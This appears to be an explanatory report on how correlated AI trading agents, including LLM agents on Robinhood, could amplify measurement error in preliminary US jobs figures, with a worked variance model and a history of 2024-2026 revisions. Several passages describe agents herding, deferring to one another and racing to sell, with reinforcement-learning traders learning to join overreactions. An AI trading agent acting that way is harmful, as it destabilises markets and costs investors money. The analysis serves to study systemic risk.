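# Correlated AI trading agents and noisy preliminary economic statistics

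## Preliminary statistics and the agents that trade on them

Preliminary economic statistics are the first figures that governments publish for employment, inflation and output. Agencies compile them within weeks from incomplete data and revise them as more data arrive. Bond, currency and share prices still move within moments of a release, and software places many of the orders that move them. Every first figure contains some measurement error, the gap between the published number and the true one. If many programs interpret the number and trade on it in the same way, prices may swing further than such an uncertain number justifies. Economists have mostly studied the errors and the programs separately, so this section introduces them separately.

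### Making the US jobs number

The standard example is the US jobs report, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) normally publishes at 8:30 a.m. Eastern time on the first Friday of the month. Each report, including the one for August, *The Employment Situation* (2026), combines two monthly surveys. The unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, and nonfarm payroll employment comes from a survey of employers. The monthly change in payroll employment is the number traders wait for.

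The employer survey is large. In early 2023 it reached about 122,000 businesses and government agencies, with some 666,000 worksites between them, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Each respondent gives the number of people on its payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th of the month. The BLS takes the respondents that have reported for both the current month and the one before, computes how much their combined employment grew, and applies that growth to the previous month's total. In simplified form:

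E(t) = E(t−1) × [Σ w·e(t) ÷ Σ w·e(t−1)] + b(t)

Here E is total employment, e is one respondent's payroll, w is the weight that makes the respondent represent similar employers outside the sample, and b is an allowance for firms that have just opened or closed. The headline figure is E(t) − E(t−1), after seasonal adjustment. Total employment is roughly 160 million, so a gain of 100,000 is a change of about 0.06 percent. An error that is negligible relative to total employment can therefore be much larger than the change in employment.

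Some of that error is sampling error. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys only a sample of employers, and a different sample would have given a different number. Many employers also answer late, so the first estimate uses only the reports received by the deadline. The formula in effect assumes that the missing employers grew at the same rate as those that reported.

Seasonal adjustment adds another error. Employers shed well over two million jobs every January, when holiday work ends, and hire again in spring. The BLS removes the usual movement for the month and publishes what remains. If its estimate of the usual January drop is off by 3 percent, the headline is off by about 75,000 jobs. The allowance b comes from a statistical model because a firm that opened last month is not yet on the BLS's sampling list, and a firm that has closed cannot answer the survey. The model extrapolates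 from past patterns, so it is least reliable at turning points in the economy, when it may err in the same direction for months.

The agency corrects these errors by publishing a second estimate a month after the first and a third a month after that. The release for February, also titled *The Employment Situation* (2026), attributes such monthly revisions to additional reports from employers and recalculated seasonal factors. That release lowered the change for December 2025 from +48,000 to −17,000, but the change for January only from +130,000 to +126,000.

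A further correction, the benchmark, comes once a year. Nearly all employers report their payrolls to the state unemployment insurance systems for tax purposes, and those records amount to a count, with no sampling involved. The BLS replaces its own total for March with the total from the tax records and spreads the difference evenly over the preceding eleven months. (Revisions can have consequences well outside statistics: in August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the BLS after a large one.)

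| Source of error | Later data that reduce it | Inside the published 90% interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Annual benchmark | Yes |
| Late reports | Second and third monthly estimates | No |
| Seasonal factors | Recalculation each month and each year | No |
| Firms opening and closing | Annual benchmark | No |

The interval in the last column is the agency's own measure of uncertainty in the headline figure. For a reported loss of 92,000 jobs in February 2026, the FRED Blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis gives a 90 percent confidence interval from a loss of 214,000 to a gain of 30,300. That is a margin of about 122,000 either way, or a standard error of about 74,000. The interval includes zero, so the sample alone does not show with 90 percent confidence that employment fell. The margin varies a little as the sample and the economy change. It was 131,500 in February 2023 and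 about 105,000 in April 2015, when the agency put the range in a headline, *Employment up 118,000 to 328,000 in April (90 percent certainty)* (2015).

Changes over longer periods can be measured much more precisely. The February 2023 interval for the twelve-month change was plus or minus 377,500, or about 31,000 per month, a quarter of the margin on a single month's figure. Traders still focus on the single month's figure because it is new.

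The report of 4 December 2026 estimated that employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, where economists had expected a gain of 90,000, as PBS News reported in *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The surprise, meaning the published figure minus the forecast, was −96,000. If the interval around the published figure is about as wide as it was in February, it runs from roughly −128,000 to +116,000. That range includes the forecast, so sampling error alone could explain the surprise.

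The same release revised the two earlier months down by a total of 78,000 jobs. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), an automatic copy of the official data, shows September cut from +60,000, which was already a second estimate, to +3,000, and October from +165,000 to +144,000. The release put employment 84,000 below the October level that the BLS had published a month before, while forecasters had expected it to be 90,000 above that level. Revisions to the earlier months accounted for nearly half of this 174,000 gap.

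### News and noise

Large revisions to a statistic are not in themselves a reason for traders to distrust it. N. Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro (1986) explained why in *News or Noise?*, which distinguished two ways a first figure can differ from the final one.

Suppose first that the agency makes the best possible use of the information it has. Its preliminary estimate x is then an efficient forecast of the true value T, and T = x + v. The revision v is news, meaning information that nobody had at the time, and it is uncorrelated with x. A trader who sees x should take it at face value, since the expected value of T given x is x. Later figures will differ from x, perhaps by a lot, but they are as likely to be higher as lower.

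Now suppose the agency publishes a raw measurement. Then x = T + e, where e is an error with no correlation to the truth. The revision removes noise. An unusually high x is in this case likely to owe part of its height to a positive e, and the sensible reader pulls it back towards what was expected beforehand. If m is the earlier forecast, the best estimate is m + k(x − m), with

k = Var(T) ÷ [Var(T) + Var(e)]

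where Var(T) is the variance of the truth around the forecast and Var(e) the variance of the error. (The formula is exact if both follow the normal distribution.) When the two variances are equal, k is one half. A surprise of −96,000 would then be evidence of a shortfall of 48,000, and a price that moved as if the whole 96,000 were real would have moved twice as far as it should.

If revisions are news, the first figure does not predict the revision, and final figures vary more than first ones. If they are noise, high first figures tend to be revised down and low ones up, and the first figures vary more. Mankiw and Shapiro applied this reasoning to early estimates of US gross national product and found large revisions. After a first estimate of zero growth, one could be only 80 percent confident that the final annual rate would lie between −2.8 and +2.8 percent. But nobody could have forecast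 the revisions from information available at the time, so they were news. How far to discount the next release therefore depends on whether past revisions were predictable, not on how large they were.

Payroll estimates do not fit neatly into either category. Sampling error is noise almost by definition, since the BLS publishes what its sample gives and does not adjust the result towards a forecast. Late reports are harder to classify. If the employers who report late differ from the punctual ones only by chance, their absence adds a little more noise. If they tend to be the ones in trouble, revisions will run downward in a slump, and a trader who knows it is a slump can partly predict them. Monthly revisions are also an incomplete measure of error. They add late reports, but the third estimate still comes from a sample, and most of the sampling error remains until the benchmark revision,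 so a figure that the monthly revisions leave unchanged can still be badly wrong.

### Three kinds of trading agent

A trading agent is software that chooses and places orders without a person approving each one. The type that has dominated trading on scheduled releases follows fixed rules. It takes the payroll number from a machine-readable feed, subtracts the forecast, multiplies the difference by a coefficient estimated from earlier releases, and sends orders within a small fraction of a second. On 4 December such a program would have computed −96,000 and bought government bonds, because weak hiring is usually thought to make lower interest rates more likely. It would have accounted for the 78,000 jobs removed by revisions only if someone had written a rule for them. Any discount for noise must be built into the coefficient, so it is the same every month.

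A reinforcement-learning trader develops its own rules by trying actions in a simulated or historical market, receiving a reward (usually profit, sometimes with a penalty for risk) and gradually favouring the actions that earned higher rewards. Training is slow, but the trained program can act very quickly. In principle, it could learn to discount a noisy release if doing so was profitable in its training data. But if the other traders in that data overreacted, and kept overreacting for as long as the program held its position, joining them was profitable instead.

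LLM agents use a large language model to make decisions. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) adopts a definition from a survey by Ding and colleagues, which describes such an agent as an autonomous system that applies the model's reasoning to tasks like market prediction, portfolio choice and risk assessment. The model is connected to financial data streams and a trading interface. Unlike conventional algorithms, it handles ordinary language and can adapt to context. Many recent designs divide the work among analyst, researcher, manager and trader agents that pass text to one another, a process that takes seconds or minutes.

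The delay gives an LLM agent time to read the whole release, including the paragraph on revisions and the technical note on sampling error. It could in principle weigh the headline number accordingly, though models may not do so in practice. The delay also means that fast programs have already traded by the time the agent decides. The agent sees both the number and the price move that followed, and it may treat the move as further evidence, even though the fast programs traded only on the same number.

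### Correlated action, herding and monoculture

In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, 13 questions about AI trading agents. Wang and Saxena report that the questions concerned both "correlated trading decisions" and "herding behavior". These are different mechanisms, and a remedy for one may do nothing for the other, though people often use the terms interchangeably.

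Correlated action means that agents buy or sell at the same time because they process the same input in the same way. For example, programs at two rival firms might each compute a surprise of −96,000 and buy bonds at the same instant without observing each other. Each would have placed the same order if it had been alone in the market.

An agent herds when it sets aside its own information to follow what others appear to be doing, so herding requires observation. For example, an LLM agent might conclude from the technical note that the November figure is mostly sampling error and decide not to trade, then see bond prices jump, suppose that somebody knows better, and buy. Hiding other traders' orders would change this agent's behaviour but not that of the two rule-based programs.

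In a monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same model or on models that behave alike. If ten thousand customers' agents all call one model, and that model treats a preliminary estimate as a settled fact, all ten thousand accounts make the same mistake. Monoculture is not the only cause of correlated action, since programs with entirely different code may still follow the same textbook rule.

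Customers of the brokerage app Robinhood, for example, can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models for their agents, according to *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026). In its own announcement, Robinhood (2026) refers to several leading AI labs and offers one OpenAI model free until the end of the year, which presumably steers people towards it. Offering more models might reduce the correlation between agents less than one would hope. Wang and Saxena cite a finding that the stock-price predictions of eight different language models move together. They also point out that builders tend to copy a few published designs, with the same models and news feeds.

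### How widely firms and individuals use AI agents

The best official count comes from the UK, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey that the Bank ran jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and published on 26 October. It drew answers from 196 firms, of which 105 completed the full questionnaire with its detailed questions on agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) sets out the levels of autonomy, which overlap because one firm may run agents of several sorts:

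| Level of autonomy | Share of full-survey respondents |
|---|---|
| Agents support decisions that people make | 80% |
| Agents carry out actions within predefined rules | 46% |
| Conditional autonomy: a person must approve certain actions | 22% |
| Broad autonomy: agents start and complete actions with little real-time human involvement | 2% |

These percentages cover all uses of agents at financial firms, and trading is a small part of them. The most common agents help with office productivity and writing code. No more than 9 percent of respondents were using agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, initiating payments or approving customer outcomes, or planned to in the coming year. With 105 full responses, 9 percent is nine firms and 2 percent is two. The results are also self-reported, and the regulators do not present them as a full picture of the sector.

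Other evidence from the same autumn also shows that institutions are holding back LLM agents. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the Financial Times. Human traders expect this to continue for some time, citing the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships, according to St. Clair (2026), *Agentic traders 'a long way off', say their human counterparts*. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee considers the use of agents in systemically important functions still limited, as Business Quarter reported in *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026). These findings do not apply to the older rule-based programs, which have traded for large institutions for many years.

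Monoculture can also come from shared suppliers, though. Outside suppliers provide 53 percent of the AI systems that the UK respondents class as highly material, up from 35 percent two years earlier, and three companies account for 79 percent of the reported cloud and computing relationships. Only 24 percent of firms claim a thorough understanding of the third-party systems they use, according to 凤凰网's account of the survey, and 81 percent rely mainly on the supplier's own assurances. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that common technologies and providers are deepening the connections across the financial system. Even if a bank's staff approve every trade, the recommendations may come from the same model its competitors use.

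Individual investors have gone further than the institutions. In May 2026, Robinhood began letting customers connect their own AI agents to dedicated accounts, where the agents can trade without a person approving each transaction. The Information put the number of these accounts at more than 70,000 in early July, when Robinhood had 27.7 million customers. By 29 September, Robinhood reported that over 150,000 customers had opened one. The count had doubled in under three months but was still only about half a percent of the customer base. Agents were using the company's tools almost 30 million times a day, or about 200 times per account, but this doesn't measure trading because a tool may only fetch a price. The number of accounts also doesn't measure how much money is in them.

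In September Robinhood also announced agents built into its app for customers with no technical knowledge. By default, the customer must approve each trade, which makes the software an adviser and not a trading agent in the strict sense, but customers can switch this setting off. A planned feature called Loops will let an agent repeat a standing instruction. Robinhood's example is to check the market every morning and trade when certain conditions hold. Thousands of customers could easily write the same instruction for 8:30 on the day of the jobs report. Webull, Public.com and eToro offer related services, according to Crowdfund Insider's *A New Era of Trading*, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced its own in June.

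None of these counts records what an agent did when a statistic came out. The Bank of England and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements are approaching the question through simulation. In their Project Logos, AI agents manage portfolios in artificial markets.

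## How a measurement error becomes a price swing: a worked model

Part of what such simulations investigate can be worked out by hand. A model with one release and one asset can separate the price movement caused by the error in a statistic from the movement caused by agents behaving alike. The model draws on separate literatures. Economists studied noisy public information long before AI agents existed, and most work on shared algorithms does not deal with economic statistics. The numbers in the example are illustrative.

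### The weight a noisy release deserves

Let s be the surprise in a jobs report. It has two parts:

s = θ + ε

Here θ is the true surprise, meaning the actual change in employment minus the forecast, and ε is the measurement error. Both average zero, both follow the normal distribution, and neither helps to predict the other. On the day of the release traders see only s. Their best estimate of θ is k*s, where

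k* = var(θ) ÷ [var(θ) + var(ε)]

This is the noise case of Mankiw and Shapiro, with the forecast already subtracted.

Suppose θ has a standard deviation of 60,000 jobs, which is an assumption, and ε has one of 75,000, which is close to the standard error of about 74,000 for February 2026. In thousands of jobs, the variances are 3,600 and 5,625, so k* is 3,600 ÷ 9,225, or 0.39. Published surprises would then have a standard deviation of 96,000, which happens to be the size of the surprise on 4 December.

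Suppose also that the asset's price moves 1 percent for every 100,000 jobs of true surprise, and a report comes in 100,000 below the forecast. The best estimate of the true shortfall is 39,000, which justifies a fall of 0.39 percent. Agents that take the figure at face value push the price down by 1.00 percent. The extra 0.61 percentage points should on average reverse when the revision arrives, although in any single case the whole shortfall may turn out to be real.

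Variances show what happens over many releases. Let the revision disclose θ in full, so that the price moves twice, by an amount proportional to ks at the release and to θ − ks at the revision. In squared thousands of jobs:

| Weight on the release | Variance at release | Variance at revision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (traders ignore it) | 0 | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| 0.39 (correct) | 1,405 | 2,195 | 3,600 |
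| 0.695 (halfway) | 4,457 | 3,053 | 7,510 |
| 1 (face value) | 9,225 | 5,625 | 14,850 |

Correctly weighting the release by its accuracy produces the same total price variance as ignoring it, because it only brings forward some of the movement that the true figure would cause anyway. Trading on the release at face value produces about 4.1 times as much. The difference of 11,250 is the amplification. It is exactly twice the variance of the error, because the error enters the price at the release and leaves it at the revision. The ratio of the two totals is therefore 1 + 2var(ε) ÷ var(θ), which depends heavily on the quality of the statistic. It would be 1.5 with an error of 30,000 jobs and 9 with an error of 120,000.

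An obvious objection is that if face-value agents overreact this badly, other traders should profit by trading against them. After the 1.00 percent fall in the example, a trader who buys expects to gain 0.61 percent at the revision, with a standard deviation of 0.47 percent, and has roughly a nine in ten chance of making a profit. Few real trades are that good, so traders should keep making this one until most of the overreaction disappears.

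But the trader may have to wait months for the annual benchmark, and other news can easily move the price by several times 0.61 percent in the meantime, so the trade is much riskier in practice than in the model. A weight of 1 is best read as an upper limit. Actual markets are probably below it, but even the halfway case doubles the total variance.

### What a variety of agents can and cannot average out

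So far every agent has placed the same weight on the release. Now agent i takes a position of ks + u(i), where u(i) is its deviation from the common response. One model's position may depend heavily on a paragraph about strikes, and another's on the unemployment rate. If the price follows the average position, the effect of these deviations on price volatility depends on the variance of their average.

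Let each deviation have variance σ², and let any two have correlation ρ. The sum of N deviations contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each. Dividing by N² gives

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe groups of language-model traders. The first term shrinks as agents join. The second, ρσ², is the risk floor, which doesn't depend on the number of agents. If σ² is 2,500 and the correlation is zero, ten agents reduce the variance to 250 and a thousand reduce it to 2.5. If the correlation is 0.4, ten agents reduce it only to 1,150 and a thousand to 1,002, just above the floor of 1,000.

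By the same relation, a crowd of N agents is equivalent to N ÷ [1 + (N − 1)ρ] independent agents. This number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 2.5 in the example. Measured values are similarly low. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found that ten copies of one model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the correlation it reports between different models implies only 2.2. For the wealth-management agents in Kohli (2026), *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, the limit is about 2.0 at the present concentration of chatbot use and would rise only to 3.5 if no provider had a significant share.

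This averaging does not reduce ε, because every agent reads the same published number and the error is therefore perfectly correlated across their positions. With face-value trading and a floor of 1,000, the variance at the release is 9,225 + 1,000 = 10,225. Making the agents' deviations completely independent would remove at most the 1,000, about a tenth. Lowering the weight to 0.39 without changing the correlation would cut the variance by about three-quarters, to 2,405. A larger σ² would narrow the gap between these remedies, but mixing models is a poor defence against an error in the data itself. Kohli's simulation found a similar pattern, with false information that reached every provider pushing prices down by 1.22 percent under today's concentrated shares and by 1.28 percent with ten equal providers.

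Variety among models can still help by changing the average weight. Individual agents may weight a release at 0.1 or 0.7, and the market will respond correctly as long as the average is 0.39. If every model treats the headline figure as fact, the average is 1, and adding another such model doesn't change it. The benefit therefore depends on whether some models discount the figure, which we can't tell from the number of providers.

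### Why firms might choose the same model anyway

Firms may share a model even if shared errors are costly. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows why, using an example from hiring. Two firms each want to hire one candidate. They choose in random order, and each takes the candidate it ranks highest among those remaining. A firm can rank candidates with its own evaluator or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking.

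If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that chooses second gets the second name on a list whose mistakes have already affected the first choice. A separate list would have given it an independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two fairly natural conditions on the rankings, there is always some algorithm that is more accurate than the human evaluators and that each firm prefers whatever the other does, even though the two firms would hire better people in total if both relied on humans. This happens in ordinary operation, without a crisis or unexpected failure.

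Trading differs from hiring, since two agents can buy the same bond, but the risk-floor formula produces a similar conflict. Suppose ten firms each have an in-house reading of the jobs report, with independent deviations of variance 2,500. The average deviation has a variance of 250. A supplier offers a better reading, with a variance of 900, and each firm that switches cuts its own error variance by nearly two-thirds. Once all ten have switched, their deviations have a correlation of 1, and the variance of the average deviation is 900, more than three times what it was. A risk department that tests the supplier's model in isolation will correctly find an improvement.

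*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) bounds the loss in a broader version of the hiring problem, with any number of firms and sources of advice. When firms choose their advice selfishly, the total value of the people they hire is at least half of the best achievable total. The paper describes this as reassuring, though a loss of up to half is not small. The guarantee also assumes that a source is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly, and without some such condition the loss has no limit. The model has no prices, so the bound does not apply to the ten firms above, where the market's error variance more than triples.

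### Guessing what other traders will do

The agents so far overweight the release by mistake. In *Social Value of Public Information*, Morris and Shin (2002) described a reason for rational traders to rely on public information more than its accuracy warrants. They started from Keynes's comparison of the stock market to a beauty contest whose prize goes to whoever best predicts the other judges' votes. A trader who plans to sell next week cares about both the true state of the economy and what other traders will believe then.

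In their model each trader chooses an action a, and wants it close both to the truth and to the average action of everyone else. With weight r on matching the others, the best choice is

a = (1 − r) × (expected truth) + r × (expected average action)

Each trader sees a public signal with precision α and a private one with precision β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the error. If r were zero, traders would give the public signal a weight of α ÷ (α + β). But every trader sees the public signal, so it predicts the others' actions better than the private signal does.

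When the public and private signals are equally precise, traders who care only about the truth give each a weight of 0.5. If r is one half, a trader who expects others to do this should put 0.625 on the public signal. If everyone does that, the best response rises to 0.656, and repeating the reasoning brings the weight to two-thirds. In general, the equilibrium weight on the public signal is α ÷ [α + (1 − r)β]. As Morris and Shin pointed out, the noise in the private signals cancels across a large population, but the noise in the public signal remains however many traders there are.

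"Social Value of Public Information," by Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin, cites a debate in Japan over whether to publish preliminary GDP figures at all, and Australia's move from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought the noise in the monthly ones was making financial markets too volatile. The paper's model shows that a more accurate public signal can make everyone worse off on average, because traders then rely less on private information that would have cancelled the signal's errors.

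Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, accepted the algebra but disputed its interpretation. More public precision does harm only if α/β is less than (2r − 1)(1 − r), which is at most one-eighth, when r is three-quarters. The public signal would therefore have to be less than an eighth as precise as a single trader's private information. Svensson thought this very unlikely for central banks, which spend far more on studying the economy than any private trader, and much the same applies to a survey of 122,000 employers. Morris, Shin and Tong (2006) accepted this conclusion in their reply, but added that the choice between publishing and not publishing has a stricter threshold, α/β = 2r − 1. If r is 0.9, publishing a statistic less than 80 percent as precise as private information does more harm than good.

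Their reply also contains an example that predates AI agents but fits them rather well. In it, traders' private signals share an error with the public signal, as they might if a faulty news story influenced both. The publisher can release an estimate that includes the shared error or a rougher one that avoids it. In one version, the first estimate has half the error variance of the second but leaves traders' actions further from the truth, with a mean squared error of 0.389 against 0.347. If AI agents' supposedly private analysis comes from one language model and one set of news feeds, it has this kind of shared error, and a statistic that looks more accurate by itself might not help.

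James and Lawler (2007), in *Optimal Policy Intervention and the Social Value of Public Information*, found that Morris and Shin's conclusions become considerably stronger once the central bank also acts directly on its information. But Angeletos, Iovino and La'O (2011), in *Cycles, Gaps, and the Social Value of Information*, studied macroeconomic statistics in a full model of the business cycle and concluded that the lessons of the beauty contest do not apply there.

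The most useful extension for the jobs example is Angeletos and Pavan's *Efficient Use of Information and Social Value of Information* (2007), which gives traders a forecast before the release. Morris and Shin's traders have no such forecast, so with no private information they are right to take the public signal at face value. In Angeletos and Pavan's model, traders first adjust the public figure towards their forecast, using a weight identical to k*, and then combine the result with their private information. The wish to match other traders distorts only the second step.

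This limits how much the beauty contest can explain. Suppose each trader has private information as precise as the discounted release. If traders have no wish to match others, they give the release half the weight, and an error of 100,000 jobs moves the average position by 0.5 × 0.39, or about 0.20 percent. With r at one half, the error moves the position by two-thirds of 0.39, or 0.26 percent. As r approaches 1, traders rationally neglect their private information, and the effect approaches 0.39 percent but never exceeds it. Traders who take the release at face value produce the full 1.00 percent move. Any response above 0.39 percent must therefore come from agents that fail to discount the figure or from trading that reacts to the price move itself.

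Angeletos and Pavan also argue that extra volatility is not always wasteful. When agents try to match one another, their actions differ less, but the average action becomes more sensitive to errors in public information. Society gains from this trade-off in some economies, such as those where one firm's investment raises the return on another's. In financial markets that work like beauty contests, however, they consider the wish to match others excessive.

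A language-model agent may have no such motive. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) distinguishes agents that act alike by default from agents that act alike because they are rewarded for coordinating. In the worked model, ρ represents the first type and r represents the second.

### Feedback and speed

The last ingredient is trading that responds to the price. Some of it is herding, and some is mechanical, such as a rule that sells after a given loss. Suppose a fraction φ of each price move triggers a further move in the same direction. An initial move of 1 leads to a second of φ, a third of φ², and so on, and the total is

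1 + φ + φ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − φ)

If φ is 0.2, the fall of 1.00 percent in the example becomes 1.25 percent. The total variance over release and revision rises from 4.1 to 6.5 times the correct level, even if the later correction triggers no further trading. Feedback can also amplify a price move when no agent misreads the statistic. With φ at 0.61, a correct initial fall of 0.39 percent grows to 1.00 percent, the same as if everyone had taken the figure at face value. An observer with only price data could not distinguish the two cases.

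In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Nagaraj and Lee showed mathematically that when agents defer to one another, a similar feedback multiplier scales up both their average behaviour and the risk floor, the part of their risk that adding more agents cannot dilute. If deference increases under stress, agents become correlated even without a shared shock. Kohli derives the same multiplier for automated selling, though in his simulations it weakens as the order imbalance grows.

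The multiplier rises faster as φ increases. Raising φ from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total move by about an eighth, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 doubles the move. A market can therefore look calm for years and still be fragile if φ is low on ordinary days and high in a panic. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) concludes from a game-theoretic model that AI makes crises faster and more severe.

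Danielsson and Uthemann argue that an institution that expects others to sell does better to sell before them, while the price is still high. AI systems that process the same data can respond to this incentive as well as human traders can, and much sooner. In their view, AI worsens existing market weaknesses, such as reliance on borrowed money and a shortage of buyers under stress, rather than creating a wholly new danger. In the worked model, common data raise ρ, and the race to sell first raises φ. Speed matters because the follow-on trades may all take place before anyone has read the technical note on sampling error.

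## The US jobs report and its revisions, 2024 to 2026

The worked model assumed an error of a given size. The recent history of the US jobs report shows how large actual corrections have been and, less clearly, how prices responded. It is evidence about noisy statistics, and very little can be learned from it about correlated agents. The table gives successive estimates of the monthly change in payroll employment, in thousands, for the months discussed below.

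| Month | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2024 | 114 | 89 | 144 |
| May 2025 | 139 | 144 | 19 |
| June 2025 | 147 | 14 | −13 |
| July 2025 | 73 | 79 | 72 |
| October 2025 | none | −105 | −173 |
| November 2025 | 64 | 56 | 41 |
| July 2026 | −23 | 21 | −10 |
| September 2026 | 29 | 60 | 3 |
| November 2026 | −6 | due January | due February |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) table of successive estimates. Price responses are harder to document because the BLS publishes each monthly revision together with the next month's first figure, so a price move at 8:30 that morning is a response to both. Only the preliminary benchmark revision is announced separately.

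### July 2024 and the yen carry trade

On 2 August 2024 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a gain of 114,000 jobs for July and an unemployment rate of 4.3 percent. Economists had expected 175,000 jobs, according to CUInsight's *July jobs report*, so the surprise was −61,000, which is less than one standard error. The unemployment rate probably alarmed traders more. It had been 4.1 percent in June, and the rise met the Sahm rule, a rule of thumb that a recession has usually begun once the three-month average of the rate is half a point above its low of the past year. (No recession followed.)

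The S&P 500 index of US shares fell 1.8 percent that day. The yield on ten-year Treasury bonds dropped by almost 0.2 percentage points to about 3.8 percent, and the dollar lost about 1 percent against other major currencies. On Monday 5 August, Japan's Nikkei index fell 12.4 percent, its worst day since 1987, and the S&P 500 lost another 3 percent. The Nikkei regained 10 percent the next day.

The yen carry trade, in which investors borrow yen at very low interest and buy higher-yielding assets elsewhere, explains much of the 12 percent fall in Tokyo, which was too large to be explained by a shortfall of 61,000 American jobs. Suppose an investor puts up $10,000 and borrows another $100,000 in yen at 150 yen to the dollar, a debt of 15 million yen. If the yen strengthens to 142, repaying the debt costs about $105,600, and the investor has lost more than half of the original $10,000. The lender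 asks for more collateral. The investor sells the assets and buys yen to repay the loan, which pushes the yen up further and puts the next investor in the same position. This feedback corresponds to a high φ in the worked model, where φ is the fraction of each price move that triggers another one.

The process had started before the jobs report. The yen had been weaker than 160 to the dollar in early July, the Bank of Japan raised its interest rate on 31 July, and by 5 August the yen was near 142. The Nikkei fell almost 6 percent on 2 August, and Tokyo had closed hours before the BLS published the report that day. The report added to the dollar's fall by making lower US interest rates more likely, which made the dollar less attractive to hold.

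The BLS then lowered its July estimate to 89,000 and raised it to 144,000 a month later. Measured against this third estimate, the shortfall was 31,000, about half of what traders saw on the day of the first release. The worked model's weight of 0.39 implies 24,000, which is close, but one month is not enough to confirm the model. The correction had no visible effect of its own on prices. The BLS published it on 4 October with a first estimate of 254,000 for September, and shares and bond yields rose in response to that estimate.

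### August 2025: the revisions were the news

On 1 August 2025, the BLS reported a gain of 73,000 jobs for July. This was 37,000 below the consensus forecast of 110,000 given by CME Group, a difference of only about half a standard error. But the same release lowered the estimated gains for May by 125,000 and for June by 133,000, revisions that the BLS called "larger than normal" (quoted in Calculated Risk (2025), *July Employment Report*). Employment was therefore about 295,000 below the level forecasters had expected, and July's shortfall accounted for only an eighth of that gap.

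"The stock market tumbled on the news," according to the news report *US employers added just 73,000 jobs in July as labor market weakens*. The S&P 500 closed 1.6 percent lower. The two-year Treasury yield, which closely follows expectations of Federal Reserve policy, fell by about a quarter of a percentage point, and the dollar lost more than 1 percent. Part of this was a reaction to new tariffs on dozens of countries, which the White House had announced the evening before. A program that only subtracts the forecast from the headline number would have treated the jobs report as a mild disappointment, so the rest of the move came either from programs that had a rule for revisions or from other traders.

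Bloomberg's *Biggest Job Revisions Since 2020 Expose Pitfall of Economic Data* (2025) attributed the cut partly to seasonal adjustment and partly to low response rates. The BLS table also lists the figures before seasonal adjustment, so the effect of late reports can be separated from that of seasonal factors. Before adjustment, May was revised down by 28,000 and June by 154,000. Additional reports from employers therefore account for 182,000 of the 258,000, or about 70 percent, and recalculated seasonal factors account for the rest. Most of the May revision was seasonal, while late reports for June lowered the count by more than the published revision did.

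President Trump called the revisions a "major mistake" and dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the BLS, the same day. Later monthly revisions barely changed the day's headline figure, the first estimate for July. The BLS moved it to 79,000 and then to 72,000.

### The benchmark revisions

On 9 September 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that employment in March 2025 had been 911,000, or 0.6 percent, lower than published. Bloomberg's *US Payrolls Marked Down a Record 911,000 in Preliminary Estimate* (2025) called the revision a record. The published data had shown employment growing by an average of 149,000 jobs a month over the year to March. Spreading the revision evenly over those twelve months lowers the average to about 73,000.

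Prices barely moved that day, with the S&P 500 rising about 0.3 percent and the ten-year yield ending slightly higher. This was partly because the estimate covered a period that had ended more than five months earlier, and partly because traders had expected most of the revision. Economists had forecast a cut of roughly 800,000 jobs, according to CBS News' *The U.S. labor market added 911,000 fewer jobs than earlier reported*, though SJV Sun's *Employment growth through March revised downward* gave a range from 400,000 to 1 million. The tax records behind the benchmark come out quarterly, so analysts could work out much of the revision beforehand.

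The truth about the year to March 2025 emerged in stages, whereas in the worked model a revision reveals it all at once and the price corrects that day. The first monthly estimates from April 2024 to March 2025 add up to 2.18 million jobs. The second and third estimates reduced the total to 1.88 million, and the benchmark removed roughly another 0.9 million. (The sums are approximate because an earlier benchmark came in between.) If prices had overreacted to the first figures, the reversal would have been spread over more than a year, and other news would have hidden it. The small move on 9 September is therefore poor evidence that traders had discounted the first estimates correctly.

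The argument over what the revision meant was mostly political. Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer said in *Secretary Chavez-DeRemer statement on BLS preliminary benchmark revision* that the revision gave Americans "even more reason to doubt the integrity of data" from the BLS. The Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning research group, replied in *Today’s BLS preliminary benchmark revisions are necessary for timely and accurate data* that timely figures need later corrections, and predicted that the final revision would be slightly less negative.

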